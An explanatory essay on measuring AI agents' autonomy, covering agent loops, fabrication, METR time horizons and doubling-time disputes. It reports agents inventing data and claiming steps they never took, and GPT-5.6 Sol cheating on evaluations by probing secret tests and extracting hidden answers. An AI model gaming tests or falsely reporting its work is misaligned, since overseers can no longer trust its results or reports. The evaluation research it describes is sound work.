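# How fast gains in AI agents' autonomy and factual reliability become gains in capability

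## The claim that autonomy and factual reliability hold language models back

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the general public began to use such models as assistants and soon ran into two faults. The models could not work alone for long, so a person had to read each answer, catch the mistake and type the next instruction. They also made things up, and their false statements were as fluent as their true ones.

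Since 2023, many researchers have argued that weak autonomy and poor factual reliability are the main limits on what language models can do. On this view, a large model already has a great deal of knowledge and a fair amount of skill, but it can't string correct steps together without supervision, and its account of the outcome isn't reliable enough to act on. Research that improved either autonomy or reliability could then raise capability within months, without waiting for a larger model.

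A less hopeful reading of the same facts is that limited autonomy and factual errors are symptoms of gaps in knowledge and reasoning. On this reading, a model that knew more and reasoned better would make fewer mistakes and so run for longer unattended, but work aimed at the symptoms would achieve little. Much of the disagreement about near-term timelines is about which reading is closer to the truth, and settling it requires knowing what an agent does, step by step.

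### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model only generates text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it outputs and feeds back the results, without a person involved at each step. That software, called the scaffold or harness, also supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the model calls in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines what happens next and when to stop.

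Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, illustrates the loop with a user who asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands on the computer, another updates a plan, another searches the web), a note on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.

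The model first outputs a short passage of reasoning about the task and a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Now that the prompt contains the file, the model can output an edit, then perhaps a command to check it, and the scaffold appends each result in the same way. The cycle stops when an output contains no tool request, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place.

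At the fortieth pass, the model has only that growing prompt to work from. If an early output contained a wrong assumption, the assumption is still there among the real command results. Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one pass, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, which keeps the run going but may lose a detail needed later.

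The bare loop stops when the model produces a message, without checking that the README now contains a diagram. Anthropic therefore advises builders to give agents "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step, such as the result of running the code, and warns that autonomy can let errors compound. A loop can carry a mistake forward, but it can also expose the mistake, because a failed command returns an error message. Whether longer runs help or hurt depends on which happens more often.

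### Three kinds of fabrication

A fabrication, which most people call a hallucination, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A birth date that a model guesses correctly and presents as fact is still a fabrication, because the model has given the reader no reason to believe it. Saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, is not fabrication. Neither is failing at a task and reporting the failure accurately, as when an agent writes faulty code and says that the tests failed.

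The simplest kind of error is a false statement, such as a wrong date or an email address that doesn't exist. Catching one requires checking it against outside evidence, which can be slow.

An invented source is a reference to a paper, court case, dataset, web page or other item that does not exist. The claim it supports may still be true. Checking a source is usually quicker than checking a claim, because the reader can look for the item. But an invented source can do more damage, because careful readers rely on citations instead of checking the claims themselves.

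A false report of work done is a statement by the system that it has carried out an action, such as running the tests, reading a file or sending a message, when it has not. Chat assistants can produce false reports too, but these matter most in agents, because agents are used to carry out tasks. The scaffold can log every tool call, so a second program can often check the report against the log without any knowledge of the outside world. It is harder to catch a report of work that the agent did, but did badly.

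Progress on one of these may not carry over to the others. A developer could train a model to decline to answer obscure factual questions and still have an agent that reports a task as finished after skipping half of it.

### The events of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks hobbyists were running it in loops. Kahn (2023) described how this began in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub. Such programs joined GPT-4 to LangChain, a tool for linking a series of prompts, and Pinecone, a database that served as a kind of memory. In Seattle the venture investor Yohei Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and built BabyAGI to try to automate the whole arrangement. His original version did not execute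 its own outputs, though other developers soon wrote versions that did.

ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, already used the idea of alternating written reasoning with actions. Agents released in the spring of 2023 showed how little code this took. The first BabyAGI had fewer than 150 lines and Auto-GPT about 7,300, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. VentureBeat reported that Auto-GPT had overtaken PyTorch, one of the standard libraries for building neural networks, in GitHub stars, a measure of popularity.

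Expectations rose as the programs gained stars on GitHub. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that such agents were "potentially much more powerful" than language models alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, thought it reasonable to expect "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as the parts improved, even with no advance in the underlying models. He also expected the experiments to show which failures came from the model and which could be fixed with the right scaffold. The programs tended to get stuck in loops, so somebody had to watch them, but he called that "easy enough to fix".

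People who tried the programs on real jobs were less impressed. A reviewer at the technology site Tom's Hardware had Auto-GPT write a company's home page and got generic copy with no facts in it. A human contractor would have asked questions, but the program had no way to do so, and the reviewer could not step in until it had finished a long list of tasks. It also made up information and claimed capabilities it did not have. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn it was an open question what these agents are suited to and how robust they are when wide use exposes them to many unusual tasks.

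The first systematic answer came later that year from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) examined how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. The researchers built four agents on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, using the same kind of loop as the README example, and gave each agent 12 tasks. These ranged in difficulty from looking up information to obtaining a volunteer student's university password through a phishing campaign, which meant researching the target, building and hosting a fake login page and writing a convincing email. The researchers oversaw the run and let no email leave the organisation.

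The agents completed 9 of the 48 attempts, nearly all on easy tasks. The transcripts contained all three kinds of fabrication. Agents invented names and email addresses instead of finding them, one made up a dataset, and some described steps they never carried out. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how a programmer independently wrote a separate agent and reproduced results from the study, which makes it less likely that a quirk in one team's software explains the failures.

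Still, the study did not establish an upper limit on what GPT-4 could do, and its researchers did not claim that it had. They ran each agent only once per task. A reader tried one of the failed tasks, counting the dogs in an image, and found that ChatGPT could do it when he pasted back only the error messages. The team replied that solving the pieces of a task is quite different from completing it alone from end to end, and that their agents often came close and then failed on something very small. The exchange illustrates the notion of autonomy, because a person who relays error messages contributes almost no intelligence but can still determine whether the task gets finished.

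One comparison in the study suggests that research can increase autonomy without a bigger model. OpenAI had given the launch version of GPT-4 more fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or feedback) than an earlier version, and the agent built on the launch version completed three more tasks. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 tasks and each agent tried each task once.

### The claim as a chain

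Put carefully, the claim that gains in autonomy or factual reliability will quickly become gains in capability has three links:

1. Research makes agents more autonomous, or makes models fabricate less.
2. That improvement lengthens the tasks that an agent can finish.
3. The ability to finish longer tasks becomes useful work.

Research might fail to reduce the two faults. Executives have more than once predicted that fabrication would soon disappear, but such predictions are only as good as the understanding of its cause. Research might also lower the measured error rate without making a model more useful. For example, a model that abstains on half of all questions will state fewer falsehoods but give fewer correct answers. Finally, the faults might shrink because models and training compute grow, rather than because of research on the faults. A forecaster would then learn more from tracking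 spending on compute than from tracking that research.

Even if these faults shrink, agents may not complete longer tasks, because they may be failing for some other reason. If most long runs fail because the model misunderstands the goal or lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, inventing fewer facts will not prevent those failures. The kind of fabrication also matters. Better answers to trivia questions would do little for an agent whose main problem is reporting that a task is finished when it isn't. Evidence for the claim would be a case where one fault became less common, the rest of the system stayed the same, and the time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability) increased.

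Finally, longer tasks may not amount to useful work. Auto-GPT treated the home page it wrote as a finished task, but the page was worthless to the person who wanted it. Test designers favour tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, and a lot of paid work has neither. Anthropic considers coding a promising field for agents because automated tests can verify the result, but adds that human review remains crucial for making sure a solution fits the wider system. If a person needs most of a day to check a day's output from an agent, the gain in capability adds almost nothing to the amount of work done. Fabrication matters here too, because how much the person must check depends on how far they can trust the agent's report.

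Even if all three links hold, "within months" could still be wrong, because the links take time. A technique could work in the laboratory this spring, lengthen the tasks the next model can complete, and reach ordinary offices two years later.

### What would count as a capability jump

Checking for Mowshowitz's "step-jumps" requires a definition. A capability jump is a rise that takes a measured capability well above its earlier trend within one model release or a few months. The hard part is deciding how far above the trend counts as "well above".

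For a measure that grows by repeated doubling, a new release's lead is the number of months by which its result arrives ahead of the trend. The trend is a straight line, ŷ = a + bt, fitted to the records set before that release, where t is time in months and y is the base-2 logarithm of the best result so far. Each doubling adds 1 to y, so the slope b is the number of doublings per month. The lead is the gap between the new result's y and ŷ, divided by b.

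If the best agents handle one-hour tasks in January and that length has been doubling every six months, the trend predicts two-hour tasks in July. A July model that manages 2 hours 10 minutes has more than doubled the record in half a year, but it is only about three weeks ahead of the trend, so this is steady growth. A model that manages eight hours in July is two doublings above the trend, which is a lead of 12 months. A reasonable threshold for a jump is a lead of at least six months that opens up within a single release or a few months and lies outside the scatter of earlier records around the trend line. The six-month figure is a convention, but some figure has to be fixed before the result comes in, because almost any new model will look like a jump to someone.

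The trend can speed up without any single release standing out. If the doubling time fell from six months to four and stayed there, the best result would grow 64-fold in two years instead of 16-fold. For anyone planning several years ahead, the faster trend may matter more than one spectacular model.

The choice of scale can also create or hide a jump. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that performance may rise continuously or abruptly depending on the measure. An agent that gets nine steps of a ten-step task right scores 0% on a test that counts only finished tasks and 90% on a test that gives credit for each step. If it then gets the tenth step right, both scores rise to 100%. The pass-or-fail score is the better guide to when an agent becomes useful to an employer, because an unfinished task, such as a bank transfer, is of little use. The graded score is better for judging how much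 the research achieved. Anyone who expects a jump therefore has to name the scale in advance. They also have to keep the scaffold and the computing budget the same throughout the comparison, or state that a change in one of them is the advance.

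## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

To tell whether agents have jumped ahead of their trend, we need a scale that suits both weak and strong models. Percentage scores do this badly. A rise from 40% to 60% means little to a reader who hasn't seen the questions, and once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them. In March 2025 METR, which had tried four early agents on 12 tasks when it was called ARC Evals, proposed measuring tasks by the hours of skilled human work they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this unit to put models from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's o3 (2025) on one chart. GPT-2 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 2 seconds, while o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take 110 minutes.

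### Choosing tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps in a developer's day, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another 97 range from a minute to 30 hours. In a 9-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. The remaining seven are research-engineering problems in machine learning, each eight hours long. A program scores every task. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers set the pass mark at the level a human reached.

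METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

The measured length of a task depends a great deal on who is timed doing it. On jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours for a new hire or a freelancer than to two hours for someone who knows the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their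 peers". The sample is unusual, since most of the people timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But if they are faster than other professionals by the same factor on every task, the bias lowers every time horizon without changing the growth rate.

People also succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR's average excludes the failures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failures and got horizons 28 to 47% longer, presumably because somebody who gives up would have needed longer than somebody who finishes. The post also describes a possible bias that its author could not test without more data from METR. If the strongest people worked on the hardest tasks, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent growth looks slower than it was.

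### From pass rates to a horizon

Each agent works alone, with the instructions that the humans had, and METR runs it six to eight times on each task. The result is a pass rate for every task. As METR (2026) sets out in a March note on its modelling assumptions, the next step is to assume that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, as the logarithm of human time rises:

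p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. METR chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. A family of 20 similar tasks counts as much as four or five unrelated ones.

When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success probability:

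t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 reproduces METR's figures for it. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. On this curve, its chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

The slope β matters as much as h to anyone who wants to rely on an agent. With the same 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and for Opus 4.6 the gap is about tenfold. Extrapolating the same curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of around 20 seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to take seriously. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short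 tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can keep running. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of running results, explains this and adds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one.

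The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell in advance which tasks the agent will complete can get a success rate much higher than 50% by assigning it only those. Without that knowledge, they will have to check everything.

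### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) released an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and measured 14 models on it. The table gives the main data points, all from before a correction METR made in March.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
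| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

Opus 4.5, released 32 months after GPT-4, could finish tasks about 90 times as long. The length of tasks that agents could finish barely changed in the first 14 of those months, then grew twelvefold in the next nine.

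These figures depend on which tasks are in the suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because a description was confusing or an agent could easily game the scoring. GPT-5's score rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The software that runs the agents changed at the same time, but METR found that this explained only a small part of the difference.

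METR corrected its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026. The procedure had penalized steep curves, a common way to keep a model from fitting noise. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 isn't directly comparable with figures METR published after the correction.

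On the corrected method, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that this is twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". The METR entry came with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so Mythos Preview could be far ahead of Opus 4.6 or only somewhat ahead.

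### Three doubling times from one series

In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 196 days for a line fitted to the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of period affects any projection. If the horizon grows from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of d days, it reaches 12 × 2^(300/d) hours after 300 days, in early December.

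| Start of the window | Doubling time | Horizon after 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 35 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 59 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours |

That is the difference between less than one 40-hour week of work and a little over three. After another 300 days, the slowest rate gives about 100 hours and the fastest nearly 1,300. The table illustrates how sensitive the result is to the rate and is not a forecast, because the rates predate the correction and the 12-hour figure does not. Forecasters who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree by a factor of more than ten within two years, just because they started their trend lines at different points.

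The long window covers more history, but much of it concerns models that could finish only tasks of a few seconds. If growth sped up in 2024, these older models pull down the estimated growth rate. There are signs that it did. Kwa and colleagues found o3 further above the long-run trend than chance would readily explain. Explaining the steeper trend would require looking at training and scaffolds. The short window picks up such a change sooner, but it depends on a handful of models, and the latest of them fall at the long end of the scale, where METR has the least evidence.

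The choice of tasks affects the rate too. Since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. Since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found a bigger discrepancy when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

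Errors in the human times matter less. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about each task's length through the whole calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual models' horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues likewise trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together, so the slope changes little.

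There is fairly good evidence that growth has been faster since 2024, but the evidence for a doubling time of exactly 89 days is weak. A planner would do better to make projections with at least two of the rates than to pick one.

### Whether every doubling is worth the same

All of these rates count an increase from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to one from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold. METR's formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount.

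Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, a spline, shared by all the AIs. They fitted the curve to the data with the constraint that longer tasks can't be easier on average. Their fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take humans equally long can differ. It draws on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses one set of answers to estimate both how hard the questions are and how able the pupils are.

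The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. An agent that could do two-minute tasks would therefore need only a small gain in ability to do half-hour ones, and its horizon would rise sharply. Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results held back from the fitting better than METR's method did, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be a product of overfitting.

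On the January figures, the horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and roughly three of those doublings lie in the flat stretch below 30 minutes. The fast trend since 2024 also begins with models at around 5 minutes. Comparing two nine-month periods gives a crude sense of the effect. The horizon went from 5 minutes to 60 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every 80 days, and from 60 to 320 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days. Two points are a poor basis for a rate, and each has a wide interval, but the comparison suggests that part of the 2024 surge came easily and that growth on the harder tasks above 30 minutes was still much faster than the 196-day average.

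Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time is a good guide to AI difficulty over the whole range. Their result affects how to read the early part of the chart. It also leaves open whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If so, horizons could leap or stall while agents improved steadily.

### Why the measurement stalled

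METR can measure an agent's horizon only if the agent passes some tasks and fails others that are harder. By early 2026 it was running out of these harder tasks. Its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none over 30 hours. Humans had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

For Opus 4.6, this produced a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Her colleague David Rein was blunter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee).

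That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than ten months of growth even at the 89-day rate. The uncertainty in a single measurement is therefore larger than the six-month lead that marks a capability jump. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the interval suggests because all the models attempt the same tasks, but this helps much less once the best model passes almost all of them.

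METR's March note shows how much the time-horizon estimate depends on which tasks are included. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.5 had often failed, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the results seem legitimate, so the drop looks like ordinary sensitivity to a small number of tasks.

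The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's horizon fall when the model does better on easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Those failures make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting a single slope for all models partly avoids this problem and predicts unseen results better than METR's usual method. It puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. Noise in the task-length estimates probably inflates the 12-hour figure as well. All of these alternative estimates fall within the published interval, but mostly because that interval is so wide.

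Cheating made it even harder to measure how long a task an agent can finish. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

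By default, METR counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If those runs count as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. METR also estimated the horizon without them, which left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. That estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

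There is something to be said for each treatment. A run in which the model steals the answer is no evidence that it could have done the work, so a failing mark is reasonable. But it is no evidence that the model couldn't have done the work, either, and a model that looks for a shortcut first may never try the honest route. METR called none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result of their review.)

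Unreliable reports also make autonomy harder to measure. An agent that submits a stolen answer as its own solution misrepresents what it did, and an automatic scorer that checks only the answer will accept it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs, and they have more to read as runs get longer.

### Longer tasks, with and without human timers

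The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but measuring how long people need for them takes a lot of skilled work. Four human attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than METR spent timing its entire original suite, and many of the attempts would fail.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose to infer the lengths from the models' own results. They also use item-response theory. In their version, the probability that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty b, multiplied by a number a for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

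log(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The fit estimates all three from a large table of passes and failures, without any information about human time. The researchers then fit a straight line relating b to the logarithm of human time for METR's 170 original tasks, whose human times are known. The line accounts for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder would take a person roughly 11 or 12 times as long.

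With this conversion, Liu and colleagues can estimate how long a human would take on any task that enough models have attempted. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions, cybersecurity challenges and office tasks from 44 occupations. They estimated a doubling time of about six months, which is close to METR's figure for the whole series and about twice the 89-day doubling time since 2024.

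Liu and colleagues describe this as an independent reproduction, but it is only partly independent. Most of the new evidence comes from other benchmarks, while the scale still depends on METR's human times. Nguyen and Fithian's objection also applies to the straight line. A line can fit well over a range from one second to 30 hours and still be inaccurate in the middle, and if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AIs, we can't tell them apart from the models' results.

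BRIDGE doesn't remove the ceiling, either. If no model solves a task, its difficulty can't be estimated reliably, so Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their cybersecurity set. To estimate tasks longer than 30 hours, they would have to extend the line past the last human measurement. The method brings many existing benchmarks onto one scale with little effort, but it can't replace timing people on 100-hour tasks.

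*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new results, published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR has added much longer tasks, going by estimates of how much time a person would need, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Comparisons between the new horizons and the old series must allow for the change of tasks, since the previous change moved GPT-5's horizon by 55% even though the model was the same.

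Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgment, and a program can't easily check the answers, which also makes it harder for researchers to train models on such work. The horizon on checkable software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how fast models will improve at work that is hard to check.

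## Which research made agents more autonomous, and by how much

A model that can work alone for longer than its predecessor usually differs from it in several ways. Its base model, the network after its first long training run on text, may be larger. Its developer may have used more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may generate more tokens before it answers, which takes more computation per use. It may also run in a better scaffold, with better tools. Progress on the main measures sped up during 2024, around the time developers began to train models to reason at length, but the published evidence doesn't show clearly how much each of these four changes contributed.

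The most informative comparisons keep the base model fixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites one in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. METR ran a set of agent tasks with several systems built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model alone completed 5% of the tasks. Further training alone raised this to 20% in the version OpenAI released. By 2024, better post-training, tools and scaffolds had raised it to nearly 40%, almost eight times the base model's rate. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of those three improvements.

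### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test can represent very different amounts of progress, so it is hard to say which technique helped more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) would have to grow to give the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

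1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute and using the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the user puts a few solved problems into the prompt with the working written out, and the model then writes out its own working before it answers. Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), both on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, chain of thought improved the smaller model's score by more than moving to the larger one did. C′/C is therefore at least 540/62, or about 9.

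The technique needs no extra training, but each answer can take up to ten times as much computation because the model also writes out its working. The figure of 9 is probably too high, because Google had trained the larger PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easier to match. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. The table gives four of the survey's estimates.

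| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several reasoning tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
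| LATS: an agent scaffold that explores many possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |

Three of the four use more compute when the model runs instead of during training. LATS considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each option, for up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt, but any gain attributed to LATS's scaffolding includes the effect of these extra calls.

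The unit generally works badly for agents. A bare language model of any size can't run code or open a web page, so no C′ exists, and Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most agent scaffolds for this reason. A milder version of the problem arises when extra training compute hardly improves a test score. Combining cleaner training data with majority voting gave an estimated gain of 1.2 million times on a maths benchmark, and they regarded some estimates of that kind as implausibly high. They also suspected that two techniques with tenfold gains would together give much less than a hundredfold gain.

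The survey dates from December 2023, before reasoning models, and its individual numbers are rough. But it showed that inexpensive work after the main training run could improve scores on particular tests as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

### The argument about removable obstacles

Aschenbrenner thought that removing obstacles that held models back, which he called "unhobbling", could improve them greatly and suddenly. He compared the models of the time to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Even a talented person would do badly, and a scratchpad would help at once. The remaining obstacles he listed in 2024 included models' lack of long-term memory, their inability to use a computer, and their mostly answering without thinking first.

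Aschenbrenner expected limited thinking time to be the most important obstacle. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that a chatbot could use coherently equal a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would equal several months. Models couldn't use that many because they eventually became incoherent or got stuck. But he guessed that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach them to catch their own errors, make plans and search among possible solutions.

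To estimate the gain, he used a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play improved results as much as about 10 times more training. If language models followed a similar rule, 10,000 times more computation during use would improve results as much as roughly 1,000 times more training compute, which he likened to the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He therefore expected further improvements to come as "step-changes".

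The argument holds only if the base model already has most of the ability it needs and a few missing skills block the rest, so that supplying them releases a lot of ability at once. If there are many obstacles and each fix helps with only some tasks, the same research would produce steady gains. Aschenbrenner allowed that the fixes might not go far enough, leaving us with expert chatbots instead of coworkers.

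OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out long reasoning before answering. Aschenbrenner had therefore identified the right technique, but this doesn't settle whether the technique released ability the models already had. One way to investigate that is to remove the written reasoning.

### What models can do without written reasoning

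*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured time horizons for models going back to 2019 when they had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. It calculated the horizons much as METR does. They doubled every 373 days under this condition, compared with every 182 days for agents with full tools.

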